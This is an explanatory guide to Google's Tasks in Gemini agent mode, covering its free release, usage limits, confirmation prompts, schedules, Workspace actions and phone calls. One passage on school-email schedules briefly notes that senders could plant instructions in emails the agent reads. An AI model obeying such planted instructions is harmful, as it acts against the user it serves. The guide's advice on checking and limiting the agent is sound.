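# Tasks in Gemini: Google's free AI agent for calls, purchases and errands

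## What Google made free in November 2026, and for whom

Tasks in Gemini ("Tasks") is a mode of Google's general AI assistant, Gemini, in which the AI carries out an errand in several steps instead of answering a question. More than a billion people use the Gemini app each month, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026). Only paying subscribers had the mode until 17 November 2026, when Google opened it to free accounts in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Google added 184 more markets on 2 December. Google Tasks, the company's to-do list app, is a separate product, but Tasks in Gemini can edit its lists.

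### An errand, with a chatbot and with an agent

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and takes actions, such as clicking or calling, to reach a goal the user sets. If a car's "check engine" light comes on, a chatbot, which only replies to messages, can list the likely causes and suggest what to ask a garage. The owner still has to call garages, find a time that fits their calendar and book it. An agent is supposed to make the appointment for them.

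Josh Woodward announced the free release in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026), a post built around errands from his own household. He is the vice-president in charge of the Gemini app and of Google Labs, the company's unit for experimental products. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) reports that when the warning light came on in Woodward's minivan, he told Gemini to arrange a service, and it phoned two nearby dealerships and found a time that fitted his Google Calendar. Gemini made the calls simultaneously, according to HelenTech's Japanese report, *Google、Gemini の「タスク」を日本など 6 か国で無料化。これまでは Google AI Pro 以上が対象* (2026).

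The program has to find businesses worth calling, talk to each, check the times they offer against the user's calendar and choose one, and each step depends on the one before. Free users get the same AI model for Tasks as for chatting. Tasks differs because Google has connected the model to a calendar, a mailbox, a web browser and a phone line, and the user has given it permission to use them.

Woodward also had Gemini trace the cause of a high electricity bill, which meant signing in to the utility's website and reading old bills in his email, and buy a USB-C charger at the best price. HelenTech also lists a grocery order through the delivery service Instacart and a forwarded school email whose dates went into the calendar. A company executive chose these examples, so they illustrate the intended use but are not evidence of how reliably it works. The minivan errand also needs phone calls,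 which Gemini makes only in the US, so a free user in Osaka has the same mode but cannot use it for that errand.

### From Gemini Agent to Tasks

Google has sold this kind of agent under three names in a year. It released the first, Gemini Agent, on 18 November 2025. According to Google's *Release Notes* (2026), the agent was available only to adults in the United States who subscribed to Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive plan. It worked only in English. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* says that users picked "Agent" from a menu, described the job, then read a plan and confirmed or declined each part. In May 2026, Google's page on usage limits still listed 200 agent requests a day for Ultra subscribers, with up to three tasks running at once, and none for any other plan.

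Gemini Agent opened websites in a fresh copy of Chrome that had none of the user's saved sign-ins. Android Authority's *Google debuts Gemini Agent* (2025) judged that this made it less versatile but also less risky than rival agents. Later versions moved away from this approach.

Gemini Spark followed on 19 May 2026. According to Google's release notes, it went first to trusted testers and then, "in the coming weeks", to Ultra subscribers aged 18 and over in the United States. Google AI Pro, the cheaper plan, was not included at launch. Spark opened to Ultra subscribers about a week after the announcement (9to5Google, *Gemini Spark rolls out to Google AI Ultra in the US*) and to Pro subscribers in July (9to5Google, *Gemini Spark rolling out to Google AI Pro users in the US*). Reports differ on which subscriptions had Spark at launch, probably in part because Google reintroduced the agent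 under its present name in October in a post that, as Rijo notes, mentioned both Pro and Ultra.

Spark could run up to 15 tasks at a time. It also introduced schedules, which run a task at a set time or when something happens, such as a certain email arriving. Google added Spark to the Gemini app for the Mac on 30 June.

Google widened the release in stages over the summer. At one point it offered Spark only in English and excluded ten markets, according to an early version of Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*. The ten included Australia, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, so at first the US was the only country in November's free release where people could get Spark even by paying. In July Google cut the exclusions to four: the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria. Android Authority reported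 that this expansion was for Ultra subscribers. US Pro subscribers got Spark the same month. About a week later, it reached paying users in more than 160 additional countries, according to the technology site Thurrott.

In October, Google moved the agent from a side menu to the app's home screen, behind a button marked "Task" next to one marked "Chat", and dropped the Spark label there. Kerns (2026), in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, quotes the notice users saw, "A new home for Spark". Google had earlier tried the wording "Assign". The agent itself did not change, and older help pages still called it Spark.

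In the US, the lowest price for access fell from $100 a month in May, when Google introduced a cheaper version of Ultra, to $19.99 in July and to nothing in November.

### The announcement of 17 November

Woodward's post made two announcements, which covered different places. The first was the free release of Tasks in six countries, for what Google called "hundreds of millions of people". It runs on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a fast model that Google had released five days earlier, on 12 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、AIに作業を任せる「Tasks in Gemini」日本でも無料に 電話代行や決済は米国限定* (2026). Google built Hydrogen for "rapid execution and everyday coding", according to its description reprinted in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The free version of Tasks does not use the heavier Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google recommends for long agentic work and offers in the Gemini app only to Ultra subscribers.

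Google also announced "advanced features, starting in the U.S." Woodward didn't list them in one place, so Rijo had to assemble the conditions from the post's footnotes and closing instructions. Phone calls to businesses work only in the US, and not in every state. Texting a request to Gemini requires a US phone number. Google said email forwarding to Gemini would also start in the US.

Rijo found that Google names no country for payments. The headline in 日本時事新聞 describes them as limited to the US, like the calls, and Rijo's summary also lists them among the features that start there. This is the natural interpretation of "advanced features", since the same post introduced payments, but Google's wording leaves it uncertain, so people outside the US can't count on Gemini to pay for things.

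The post made the two sets easy to confuse by stating the limits separately. In a sentence quoted by らぼまる's *Google、Gemini 4 Hydrogenを無料展開 複雑タスク対応* (2026), it invited readers to try "these new capabilities today" through the switch in the app, by text or by email, as if all three routes were open to everyone.

| Feature | Where Google offers it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on a free account | US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India from 17 November 2026; 184 further markets from 2 December; not the EEA or the UK | Runs on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, within the free usage limits |
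| Phone calls to businesses | US | Not in five states |
| Requests by text message | US | US phone number with an eligible mobile carrier |
| Requests by forwarded email | "Starting in the U.S." | None stated |
| Card payments | No country stated | The user approves before Gemini gives out payment details |

### What the $19.99 paid for

Google never sold Tasks separately. The figure in headlines about a "$19.99 task mode" is the monthly US price of Google AI Pro, a bundle that included the agent, according to TNW's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026). Google's British plan page, where Pro costs £18.99, also lists 5 terabytes of online storage, a stronger AI model, Gemini inside Gmail and Docs, credits for making video, a basic YouTube subscription without most of the advertising, and a plan for Google's home cameras. Someone who subscribed only for the agent can now reconsider,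 but the change saves no money for a subscriber who still needs the storage.

Before the change, a user who cancelled Pro lost all access to the agent. Google let running tasks finish but paused the user's schedules until they paid again, according to its *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*.

Free users still get less than paying users, mainly in how much work they can hand over to Gemini. Google measures use of the Gemini app by the computing power each request uses, so a complicated request counts for more than a simple one. The allowance refills every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap. Google AI Plus, the $4.99 plan, has twice the free allowance, and Pro has four times. The two versions of Ultra have 20 and 80 times the free allowance.

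Google publishes these multiples but doesn't say how many errands the free allowance covers, and the number would depend on the errands. Under Spark, tasks drew on the same allowance as ordinary chat. If that still holds, a free user who assigns Gemini one long task may have little left for questions until the next refill. Buying credits extends the limit.

The other restriction is on schedules. Paying Spark users could have a task run hourly, daily, weekly, monthly or yearly, or whenever an email arrived or a news event occurred, and could keep 50 schedules active. *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that a schedule on a free account runs at most once a day. That article, from a small technology site, is the only source for the cap, so the claim deserves some caution. If it is right, a free user can get a summary of the morning's mail but cannot have Gemini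 check every hour whether a sold-out item is back in stock.

Under Google's rules for Spark, a scheduled task does not run if it comes due after the user has exhausted the usage allowance or while 15 tasks are already under way. The 15-task limit appears to be the same for free accounts. *Agent Gemini Tasks je nově zdarma ve 190 zemích* (Kárník, 2026), a Czech report on the December expansion, describes it as a feature of the free mode.

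Free users also cannot choose a stronger model. Pro adds Gemini 4 Neon, which Google promotes for several uses, including handing off multi-step jobs, and Ultra adds Carbon. It is hard to tell from product descriptions how much difference this makes to an errand.

Spark also had requirements unrelated to price. Users had to be adults with a personal Google account, not one from an employer or school, and had to leave on "Keep Activity", which lets Google save a record of their Gemini use. Google has given no sign of dropping these requirements for free users.

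### Six countries, then 190, without Europe

The six-country limit of 17 November applied only to free access, and paying subscribers could use the agent in other countries too. Brazil, for example, was on none of Google's lists of exclusions, and Google sells Ultra there. Ultra subscribers in Brazil could therefore use Spark by July, while free users still had no access on the day of Woodward's post. In Japan only the price changed, since HelenTech notes that subscribers to Pro and above already had Tasks. By then Google had lowered the minimum plan abroad from Ultra, which the summer version of its schedules page still required everywhere outside the US.

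The gap between paying and free users did not last long. According to Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, Woodward announced on X on 2 December that Tasks had reached 184 more markets and credited new Gemini models for the expansion. With the first six, that makes 190 countries and territories. Simons describes Tasks as a feature that phones businesses and makes purchases, which is accurate for the US. As Simons reports it, Woodward's announcement does not extend the calls to the new markets.

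The largest gap in availability is Europe. Google's help pages excluded the EEA, the UK and Switzerland from Spark from the summer onwards, for both paying and free users. TNW pointed out in September that Google had given no reason, and that Europeans were buying the same plans at the same prices without the feature Google was using to sell them. Google's British plan page lists Tasks as a benefit of Ultra, which costs £79.99 a month or more, but only "in select countries", which do not include the UK.

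After the December expansion, Woodward wrote, "We're hoping to enable it for Europe next… stay tuned!" but gave no date. Simons suggests that privacy regulation caused the delay, but this is the reporter's inference, and Google has not said so. Nigeria was on the same list of exclusions in the summer, and its current status is unclear from Woodward's remark about Europe.

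## Giving Gemini a task and following its progress

### Writing the request

The Gemini app has "Chat" and "Task" buttons above the text box. To start a task, the user selects "Task", describes the job and submits it. Google defines a task as a "high-level goal" that Gemini manages for the user, and gives the example "Plan and manage my business trip to London." The user can attach files from a device or from Google Drive. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, the product page for the free version, includes sample requests to plan a family calendar from attached school and soccer schedules and to make an expense report from attached pictures of receipts. A user who doesn't know where to begin can type "interview me", and Gemini will help set up a first task through conversation.

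In early November, Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in *Google may already be having second thoughts about this recent Gemini change* that Google might replace the buttons with a setting called "Answer type". The setting would let users make Chat or Tasks their default.

Wording matters more here than in a chat, because Gemini acts on its interpretation of the request, often while the user is doing something else. Take a parent who needs a room for a child's party (an invented illustration, not a test of the product). A vague request would be "Find somewhere for Maya's birthday party." A precise one for the same errand would be:

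> Find a room for Maya's birthday party on Saturday 16 January, 2 to 5 pm, for 15 children, within five miles of home and for no more than $250. Sunday the 17th is fine if Saturday is full, and a church hall is as good as a play centre. Email the three best places to ask if they are available and what they charge. I need answers by Thursday 17 December. Don't book anything.

| Detail missing from the vague request | What Gemini might do |
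|---|---|
| Date of the party | Find Maya's birthday in the calendar, a Thursday, and look for rooms on that day |
| Number of children | Ask, or choose a room that is too small |
| Budget | Ask, or rank places by their reviews and ignore the price |
| Acceptable substitutes | Report that nothing is free on Saturday, or pick an alternative the parent dislikes |
| Deadline for answers | Write to the venues without asking them to reply by any date |
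| Where to stop | Return a list of links, or start filling in a booking form |

Gemini is more likely to ask for missing information if it can't continue without it, such as which town to search in. A missing date is riskier because Gemini may take a plausible but wrong one from the calendar without asking, and the parent may not notice until a venue replies about the wrong day.

### The plan and the progress panel

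Once the user submits a request, Gemini shows what it plans to do. For the party, the plan might be to check the calendar, search for rooms, compare prices and draft three emails. The user can correct a misunderstanding most easily at this point, because Gemini has not yet contacted anyone.

Each task has its own thread, a conversation in which the user can add or change instructions while Gemini works. A panel beside the thread, which Google calls the work panel, shows completed, current and planned steps under "Progress". It also lists the files Gemini has read or changed, which the user can open from there, and any schedules attached to the task, with controls to pause and resume them. The user can click a small progress marker at the top of the thread for a quick look.

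The product page illustrates this with a meal-planning checklist at 40%. The percentage shows how much of the list Gemini has completed, but a completed step can still be wrong. If Gemini has marked "compare prices" as done, the user would need to open the comparison to check it.

Users don't have to keep the thread open. MobileSyrup's *Tasks in Gemini is now in Canada, can do your busywork* (2026) describes the mode as designed for long projects that run in the background. Tasks and chats share one history list, which users can filter by status. HelenTech's *Gemini アプリに「チャット」と「タスク」の切り替えが追加。Gemini Spark がメインのチャット画面に統合* lists the filters as "all", "ready", "needs checking" and "in progress". Its writer tried the new layout on a Pixel phone in October.

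"Needs checking" is the one to look at often, because Google advises users to monitor a task regularly in case Gemini needs something from them. If the parent sends the request on Monday morning and misses a question Gemini asks ten minutes later, the enquiries may still be unsent that evening.

### Confirmation prompts

A confirmation prompt is a pause in which Gemini asks the user to approve a step before taking it. Google says it designed Gemini to ask before "certain actions", and gives these examples:

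- sending messages;
- modifying the user's data;
- making purchases;
- submitting forms on websites;
- signing in to a website with the user's Google account;
- starting a task in a web browser, when Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share personal information with them.

Gemini also asks before it edits a document, spreadsheet or presentation that the user shares with other people. It needs approval before giving out payment details and, according to Steele, private account information. Phone calls have a separate approval step.

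Google doesn't guarantee that its safeguards will prevent every unintended action, and it documents at least one exception to the confirmation prompts. Gemini can change or delete many private items at once in Google Tasks, the to-do app, without asking, so the user has to check such a request before submitting it.

For browser tasks, Google tells users to check that Gemini has correctly understood the request, the web page and their personal information. The same checks work for other prompts. Before approving an email to a church hall, the parent should check the recipient's address, the date and the number of children. The email should ask for a price without accepting a booking, and leave out anything the hall doesn't need, such as Maya's school or the family's home address.

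When a task changes existing data, the user instead needs to check what Gemini will overwrite or delete and whether they can recover it. After Gemini acts in Gmail, Calendar or another of Google's office apps, its message links to the item, where the user has to undo the change by hand. This works for a calendar entry with the wrong time but helps little once a venue has read an email.

### Stopping a task or taking it over

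Gemini has two stop buttons. The one in the task's text box cancels the whole task. The other appears in the side panel of Google's Chrome browser when Gemini is operating the user's own copy of Chrome, and it stops only the browsing. Gemini may then continue the task in a remote browser, which runs on Google's computers, or with another tool, or it may abandon the task.

Users can take over steps that they would rather do themselves or that Gemini can't do. The user opens the remote browser from the work panel, clicks "Take over task", completes the step and clicks "Go back to Gemini". Gemini may also ask the user to take over, for instance when a page requires a password. Google warns users not to type passwords, card numbers or other sensitive details into the task thread, but to take control of the browser and enter them on the web page.

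Users can also switch the agent off in settings. This pauses tasks and schedules without deleting them, and Gemini resumes them automatically when the user turns the agent back on. A user who switched it off because of one badly written schedule also needs to pause or delete that schedule, or it will resume with the rest. Deleting a task's thread also deletes its schedules.

### Schedules and skills

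A schedule sets when Gemini carries out a task. One of Google's examples is a daily update on AI news at 8 am. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a particular kind of job, including which tools to use. Google's example combines two skills, "Travel Booking" and "Gmail Writing", to rebook a hotel room and send a confirmation. The user can choose a skill by typing a forward slash and its name, or Gemini can apply one when it seems relevant.

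The parent in the illustration could save the rules for writing to venues as a skill: ask for the price, give the number of children, and never mention the address. The parent would then need to write only a short request for the next party.

Besides time-based schedules, Google's help page on schedules describes two types that respond to events. A Gmail monitor starts a task when an incoming message matches a filter. For example, Gemini might draft a reply when the user's manager writes. A topic monitor tracks subjects such as news, finance, sport or local events. Google's example is a schedule that emails the user about each new pop-up restaurant announced in their city and suggests a time to go.

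Event schedules are a poor choice when exact timing matters. Google advises against using one to buy tickets the moment they go on sale. Even time-based schedules run only approximately on time, and heavy traffic can delay them. They also stay in the time zone where the user created them, so a 7 am summary set up in New York arrives at 4 am for someone who has flown to Los Angeles, unless they ask Gemini to change it.

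The user can describe any schedule to Gemini in a task thread. For time-based schedules, the user can also fill in a form with fields for the name, timing and instructions. A "Run now" command lets the user watch a test run, which is worth doing before leaving the schedule to run unattended.

Gemini runs schedules on Google's computers, so the user's phone can be off. Google warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action. Confirmation prompts reduce this risk, but only for steps that trigger one. For example, a user might schedule Gemini to sort incoming mail each night but describe the wrong messages. If Gemini treats the sorting as already authorised, the user won't discover the mistake until morning. Google recommends not scheduling anything sensitive.

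Google's help pages are inconsistent about whether the agent works when the device is off. In July Google wrote that it keeps working, but on its October page about managing tasks it says that schedules will not run "if your device is off". That line may refer to jobs that need the user's own computer, since Google also warns on the same page about schedules running while the user is offline. A user who depends on a schedule should test it with the device off.

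Gemini also has an older feature, scheduled actions, which automates some actions in ordinary chats. In April, Google limited it to ten active actions at a time. HelenTech found both tasks and scheduled actions on the app's new "Scheduled" page, grouped as active, paused, completed and suggested, so users can easily confuse the two.

### Speaking, texting and emailing a request

Users can give Gemini tasks in the mobile app, on the web at gemini.google.com and in the Mac app. They can also speak them in Gemini Live, the app's mode for spoken conversation. *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* (Joshi, 2026) gives the example of a parent who listens to a summary of the day, then asks Gemini to turn emailed event invitations into calendar entries with driving times. Live passes the task to the agent without the user choosing a mode, but the user must first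 connect the relevant apps.

When Joshi, who directs the product at Google, announced this in August, it required a Pro subscription. It is unclear whether the free release removed that requirement. According to *Gemini Live is testing a new Activity tab* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026), Google is also testing an "Activity" tab in Live for checking on one-off and scheduled tasks. Rao and AssembleDebug found the tab in unfinished code.

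Users can also reach Gemini by text message or email, newer options that Google calls Channels. Texting requires a US number, an eligible carrier and RCS, a messaging standard that has been replacing SMS. Schenck (2026) notes in *Gemini is getting text message and email control through Channels* that Google does not specify which carriers are excluded, and that users of Google Voice, its internet phone service, cannot text Gemini yet.

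Kellen (2026), in *Go Ahead and Text or Email With Gemini to Do Your Tasks*, and Steele give the setup steps for texting:

1. Open the Gemini app on an Android phone or iPhone and tap "Settings".
2. Tap "Channels".
3. Under "Text with Gemini", tap "Set up".
4. Verify the phone number.

Gemini requires users to verify their number again after changing their phone or SIM card. Users can text Gemini to start a task, check a task's progress or ask a question about it. Schenck doubts that many people will need to text Gemini, since anyone whose phone supports RCS could open the Gemini app instead.

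Sood (2026), in *Google Messages gets Gemini Tasks integration*, reports that in a test version of Google's messaging app, Gemini can also text the user first, sending price-drop alerts, delivery updates, subscription reminders and daily briefings. This feature too is limited to the US, and the user must have enabled Tasks in the Gemini app.

To use email, the user taps "Turn on" under "Email with Gemini" on the same Channels screen, then writes to gemini@google.com. A message can carry up to ten attachments, and users can get around that limit by linking to files in Google Drive. Email is probably the more useful of the two channels because so many errands arrive that way. *Gemini Takes Tasks by Email* (Touil, 2026) mentions bills, bookings and PDFs as things people can forward. A forwarded bill still needs an instruction, such as "Add the due date to my calendar", so that Gemini has less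 to guess.

### How much Gemini will do at once

A user who already has 15 tasks running must wait for one to finish before starting another. That limit still seems to apply after the free release, but it is less certain that free users can keep up to 50 schedules active, as subscribers could.

Most free users will probably reach the usage allowance before they have 15 tasks running. Google counts the complexity of the request, the features involved and the length of the conversation, so a long thread with many corrections uses more of the allowance than a clear request that works the first time. The app warns users when they are close to the limit. "Usage Limits" in the settings also shows their usage as a percentage, according to T3's *Google's huge Gemini changes just kicked in*. Users may want to check it before an important scheduled task, because Gemini skips the run if the allowance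 has gone.

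## Letting Gemini act in Gmail, Calendar and Drive

The user has to give Gemini access to Gmail and Calendar before a task can sort mail or check a date against the calendar. Google groups these two apps with Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, the note-taking app Keep and Google Tasks under the name Google Workspace.

### Connecting Google Workspace

The user connects Gmail, Calendar and Drive through Connected Apps, the list of Google and outside services that Gemini may read and act in. heise's *Gemini Live gets access to calendar, notes, tasks and maps* describes a "Google Workspace" switch in the Gemini app's settings. According to Android Authority, that one switch covers Gmail, Docs, Drive, Calendar, Keep and Google Tasks. Both descriptions predate Tasks, but Google still treated Workspace as a single connection in October 2026. A parent who wants help only with the calendar therefore probably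 has to let Gemini search the mailbox too.

Older instructions direct users to an "Extensions" menu, but Google (2025) had renamed these connections "Workspace apps" by the time it made them generally available.

Gemini can also use Contacts, Google Photos, YouTube and search services such as Maps and Flights. Including other companies' services, it now connects to more than 60 popular apps, according to *What free Gemini Tasks means for your workday* (Owen, 2026). Owen argues that now the mode is free, users mainly have to decide which accounts to connect. They can disconnect an app at any time (AlternativeTo, *Google Gemini can now handle real-world tasks*, 2026), but disconnecting Gmail doesn't recall emails that Gemini has already sent.

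Google also builds Gemini into the Workspace apps. In September it upgraded that version so that someone working in Gmail or Docs could ask for a job involving several apps (Google, *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace*, 2026). Google announced the upgrade to Workspace customers, mostly businesses and schools. Tasks is part of the separate Gemini app.

### What Gemini can read, create and change

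In October, Google listed the actions the agent could take in each app. The table sorts them by their consequences.

| App | Read | Draft or create | Change or send | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Search and summarise messages | Write drafts | Reply, forward, label, archive, unsubscribe from mailing lists | Before sending |
| Calendar | Check events, find times when everyone is free | Add events | Answer invitations, move or cancel events | No separate rule for Calendar |
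| Drive | Search for files, read them and their details | See Docs, Sheets and Slides | Rename or delete files | No separate rule for renaming or deleting |
| Docs | Read text and comments | Create documents | Edit text, add images | Before editing a shared document |
| Sheets | Read data and comments | Build spreadsheets with tables and formulas | Edit data and formatting | Before editing a shared spreadsheet |
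| Slides | Read slides and comments | Make a presentation from a prompt | Edit, add or remove slides | Before editing a shared presentation |
| Keep | Find notes and lists | Create private notes and lists | None listed | No separate rule for Keep |
| Google Tasks | Find tasks and reminders | Add tasks and reminders | Update or delete them | Not needed for bulk changes to private tasks |

If an app has no rule of its own, Gemini follows the general rule of asking for confirmation before it modifies the user's data, but Google doesn't define "modifying". Deleting a file surely counts, but adding an appointment to an empty afternoon may not. The special rule for shared documents also suggests that Gemini may edit private ones with less checking, so users may not get a prompt before every change to their own files.

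In Gmail, a user who asks Gemini to "draft a reply" instead of sending one can correct the wording before anyone else sees it. Archiving a newsletter only moves it out of the inbox, but a user who unsubscribes and regrets it has to sign up again.

Changing a Calendar event that has guests, such as by cancelling a meeting or declining an invitation, can disrupt other people's plans, while moving a private reminder affects nobody else. Renaming or deleting a file in a shared Drive folder can also disrupt other people.

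Gemini can do the least in Keep. Android Central's *Gemini for web gets support for Google Keep and Tasks extensions* reported that an earlier version couldn't modify, delete or share notes, and Google's October list still included only finding and creating notes.

Google Tasks needs the most care because Gemini can make bulk changes there without confirmation. If a user writes "clear out my old to-dos", meaning the finished ones, Gemini might also delete overdue tasks that the user still has to do. It is safer to ask Gemini first to list the items it would delete, without changing anything, and then to name the ones to remove.

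Users can also mark a routine action as "Always allow", which lets Gemini repeat it without asking, according to AlternativeTo. Neither AlternativeTo nor Owen specifies which actions qualify. The option best suits changes that are easy to reverse and affect only the user, such as adding private calendar entries, and is a poor choice for sending email.

### The "deeper" integration of November

Google promised "deeper Google Workspace integration" in the summary line of Woodward's announcement, but did not specify there what it had added to the October list. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) goes through each of the post's examples and mentions no new action in any Workspace app. Owen's list of changes doesn't include one either.

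The clearest addition is email forwarding. Woodward's errands used abilities that Google had already documented in October, such as searching his email for old bills and adding a car service to his calendar. "Deeper" may mean that Gemini performs the same actions better, or that Google left some additions out of the summary. Until Google publishes a newer list, the October one is the best guide to what Gemini can change.

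### The $389 electricity bill

Woodward asked Gemini to explain a high electricity bill of $389, a job that required it only to read and reason. According to Newsroom America, Gemini analysed past statements and attributed the cost to the home's heat pump, an electric heating and cooling system, which was switching on at around 4 pm, when electricity cost the most.

To support that answer, Gemini needed four kinds of evidence:

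- earlier bills, to establish what the household normally paid;
- the price plan, to find out when electricity cost more;
- the times at which the house used electricity, which a monthly total does not show but a smart meter's hourly readings do;
- a reason to connect the 4 pm use with the heat pump and not with an oven or a car charger.

The last is the hardest to get from bills because an ordinary meter measures the whole house. Newsroom America doesn't explain how Gemini made the connection. Gemini could have used a thermostat's records or guessed from the size and timing of the load.

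The explanation also doesn't account for the sudden rise. If the heat pump had come on at 4 pm every day for a year, the earlier bills should have been high too. A sudden rise needs a recent cause, such as cold weather, a new thermostat setting or higher prices.

A user who gets an answer like this can check it in four steps:

1. Compare the kilowatt-hours on each bill as well as the dollars, and the number of days each bill covers. If the household used about the same amount of electricity as before, the price or the time of use must have changed.
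2. Check the price plan. Many utilities charge more at busy times, an arrangement known as time-of-use pricing, and Google advises customers to ask their provider for the exact hours and rates. The details matter: PSEG Long Island's *Cooling and Heating Your Home* tells customers on its plan that weekends and federal holidays have no peak hours.
3. Look at the hourly readings on the utility's website for several weekdays. If use jumps at 4 pm, compare those days with the thermostat's schedule.
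4. Calculate whether the heat pump could have added enough to the bill.

The calculation can show how much of a high bill is due to peak pricing. In an invented example, a heat pump draws 3 kilowatts from 4 pm to 7 pm on 21 weekdays, using 3 × 3 × 21 = 189 kilowatt-hours. That electricity costs $75.60 at a peak price of 40 cents per kilowatt-hour but would cost $28.35 at an off-peak price of 15 cents, so running the pump at peak times adds $47.25. If the household normally pays $240 and receives a bill for $389, the timing would explain less than a third of the $149 increase, and the user would need to look for another cause.

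The user can also test the explanation by changing the thermostat's schedule for a few days. For summer weekdays, PSEG Long Island suggests cooling the house ahead of the peak, starting at noon. If the 4 pm jump disappears from the hourly readings, the heat pump probably caused it.

### A recurring job: school dates

Turning school emails into calendar entries is a more typical use of Workspace, and it involves changing the user's data. Owen describes Google's example, in which Gemini did this with a batch of forwarded emails in under a minute. It also flagged that one event clashed with basketball practice, which required comparing the new dates with existing ones.

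A parent can have Gemini do this regularly by setting up a schedule. Maya's parent, from the earlier party example, might write:

> Every evening at 6, read today's emails from Maya's school, including attachments. Add each event to my calendar with "School:" at the start of the title, and put the email's subject line and date in the description. If the event is already there, update it instead of adding another. Don't invite anyone. If a date or time is unclear, ask me instead of guessing. Finish with a list of the emails you read and the entries you added or changed.

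Running once a day is often enough for school notices, and it fits the limit Kowalski reported for free accounts. The "School:" label lets the parent find all of Gemini's entries with one search, and the subject line shows which email each entry came from. Limiting the job to the school's emails means Gemini acts on fewer messages from strangers, who could plant instructions in them.

Suppose the school announces a concert on Thursday 17 December at 6 pm. The job could go wrong in several ways:

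| Error | Possible cause | How it would appear | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | The email said "next Thursday" | The concert is in the calendar for 10 December | Open the original email and move the entry |
| Duplicate | The school sent a reminder with a different title | The calendar has both "Winter concert" and "Year 4 carols" at 6 pm | Check which email has the latest details and delete the other entry |
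| Outdated entry | The school moved the concert to 5 pm and Gemini missed the change | The entry still shows 6 pm | Change the time and ask Gemini to check for other updates |
| Missed message | A teacher wrote from a personal address, or Gemini skipped a run because the usage allowance had gone | Nothing appears | Add the event and include the teacher's address in the instruction |

A missed message is the hardest error to notice, because an empty day in the calendar could mean that the school planned nothing or that Gemini overlooked an email. The list at the end of each run helps, but for the first couple of weeks the parent should also search Gmail for the school's messages and compare them with the list. A wrong date is easier to find, but only if the parent checks the entry against the email. A clash warning may not reveal it, since the wrong day may be free.

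### Undoing a change

If a schedule caused the mistake, the user should pause it first, or the next run may repeat the error. They can then correct the item through the link in Gemini's message. For items added to a to-do list, Google's *Capture your tasks & reminders with Gemini Apps* also describes an "Undo" option in the confirmation notification.

Google's apps have their own recovery tools, which predate Tasks. Drive and Calendar keep deleted items in a trash folder for a limited time. Docs, Sheets and Slides store earlier versions of a file, so a user can restore a paragraph or a column of figures that Gemini overwrote. Before a large clean-up, it is safer to have Gemini delete one unimportant file and then try to recover it.

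It is better to copy a Google Tasks list into a document before asking Gemini to change it in bulk. If Gemini deletes the wrong items, the user can then look them up and add them again.

Some changes reach other people before the user can reverse them. Gmail lets a sender take back a message only within a few seconds, so if Gemini sends one while the user is away, the user will probably have to send a correction. The user can restore a cancelled meeting, but the guests may already have made other plans, so the user should contact them too.

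## Asking Gemini to phone a business

Gemini can phone a business, talk to whoever answers and report back in the task thread. It does this with Duplex, a system for automated phone calls that Google introduced in 2018.

According to *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (Faisal, 2026), Gemini calls a business when it can't handle a request through a website or booking form. A user who asks for a restaurant table may therefore get an online booking without a call. In 2019, Google's older voice assistant also tried online booking partners first and phoned the restaurant only if they had no suitable slot (Fortune, 2019). Someone who wants a conversation, perhaps to ask which tables are quiet, may need to tell Gemini to phone.

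### A call from start to finish

The user can name a business or describe one for Gemini to find, such as "the nearest tyre shop". According to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), the user must be an adult in the United States with a personal Google account and a device set to English, and Gemini calls only verified US businesses with US numbers. It therefore can't ring a babysitter or a neighbour. "Verified" presumably means that the owner has confirmed the business's listing with Google.

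Before dialling, Gemini shows the user the number it will call and the information it would share. The user approves a brief made up of these details and their own instructions. The number is worth checking if the business has several branches. The user should also remove anything the business doesn't need to know, because the call is recorded.

The business answers on its ordinary phone and needs no special software. It may not get the call immediately. According to Google's help page for businesses, which covers similar calls from Search and Maps, Google avoids calling late at night or early in the morning. If Tasks follows the same rule, a request made at 11 pm would wait until the next day.

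Gemini starts the call by disclosing that it is an AI. According to Faisal, it says that an automated system is calling from Google, while GeekRadar reports that it introduces itself as Google's AI assistant calling on a recorded line. The person who answers can then continue, hang up or ask Google to stop calling.

Some businesses answer with a recorded menu ("press 2 for service") or put callers on hold. Google phones some businesses in advance to map their menus, according to the same help page, but it hasn't confirmed that Tasks uses these maps. Gemini can wait through hold music, as it did in Google's main example.

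Once a person is on the line, Gemini makes the request and can respond to a counteroffer. If the business proposes something outside the user's instructions, Gemini ends the call and reports back. GeekRadar found that the user gets a summary and a transcript afterwards. The transcript is the better record of what the business agreed to, because "They can fit you in" in a summary might mean only a place on the waiting list.

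The transcript may not reveal every mistake, however. If the system misheard "the 15th" as "the 16th", the wrong date would probably appear in the transcript too. A text or email confirmation from the business is a better check.

After the call, Gemini can add the appointment to Google Calendar if the user has connected it. The entry is based on Gemini's interpretation of the call, so it doesn't independently confirm the booking.

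### Two dealerships and a 2019 Honda Odyssey

Google's most detailed public example of these calls is a service appointment Gemini booked for Woodward's minivan, a 2019 Honda Odyssey. He had asked for an early slot on Friday. According to Newsroom America, Gemini found the two nearest dealerships on Google Maps, waited on hold and had the booking in his calendar in under five minutes.

Calling both dealerships at once, as Gemini did, saves time mainly because the waits overlap. If each call took four minutes, a person phoning one dealership after the other would need eight minutes, while Gemini would need about four, plus the time to find the numbers and write the calendar entry.

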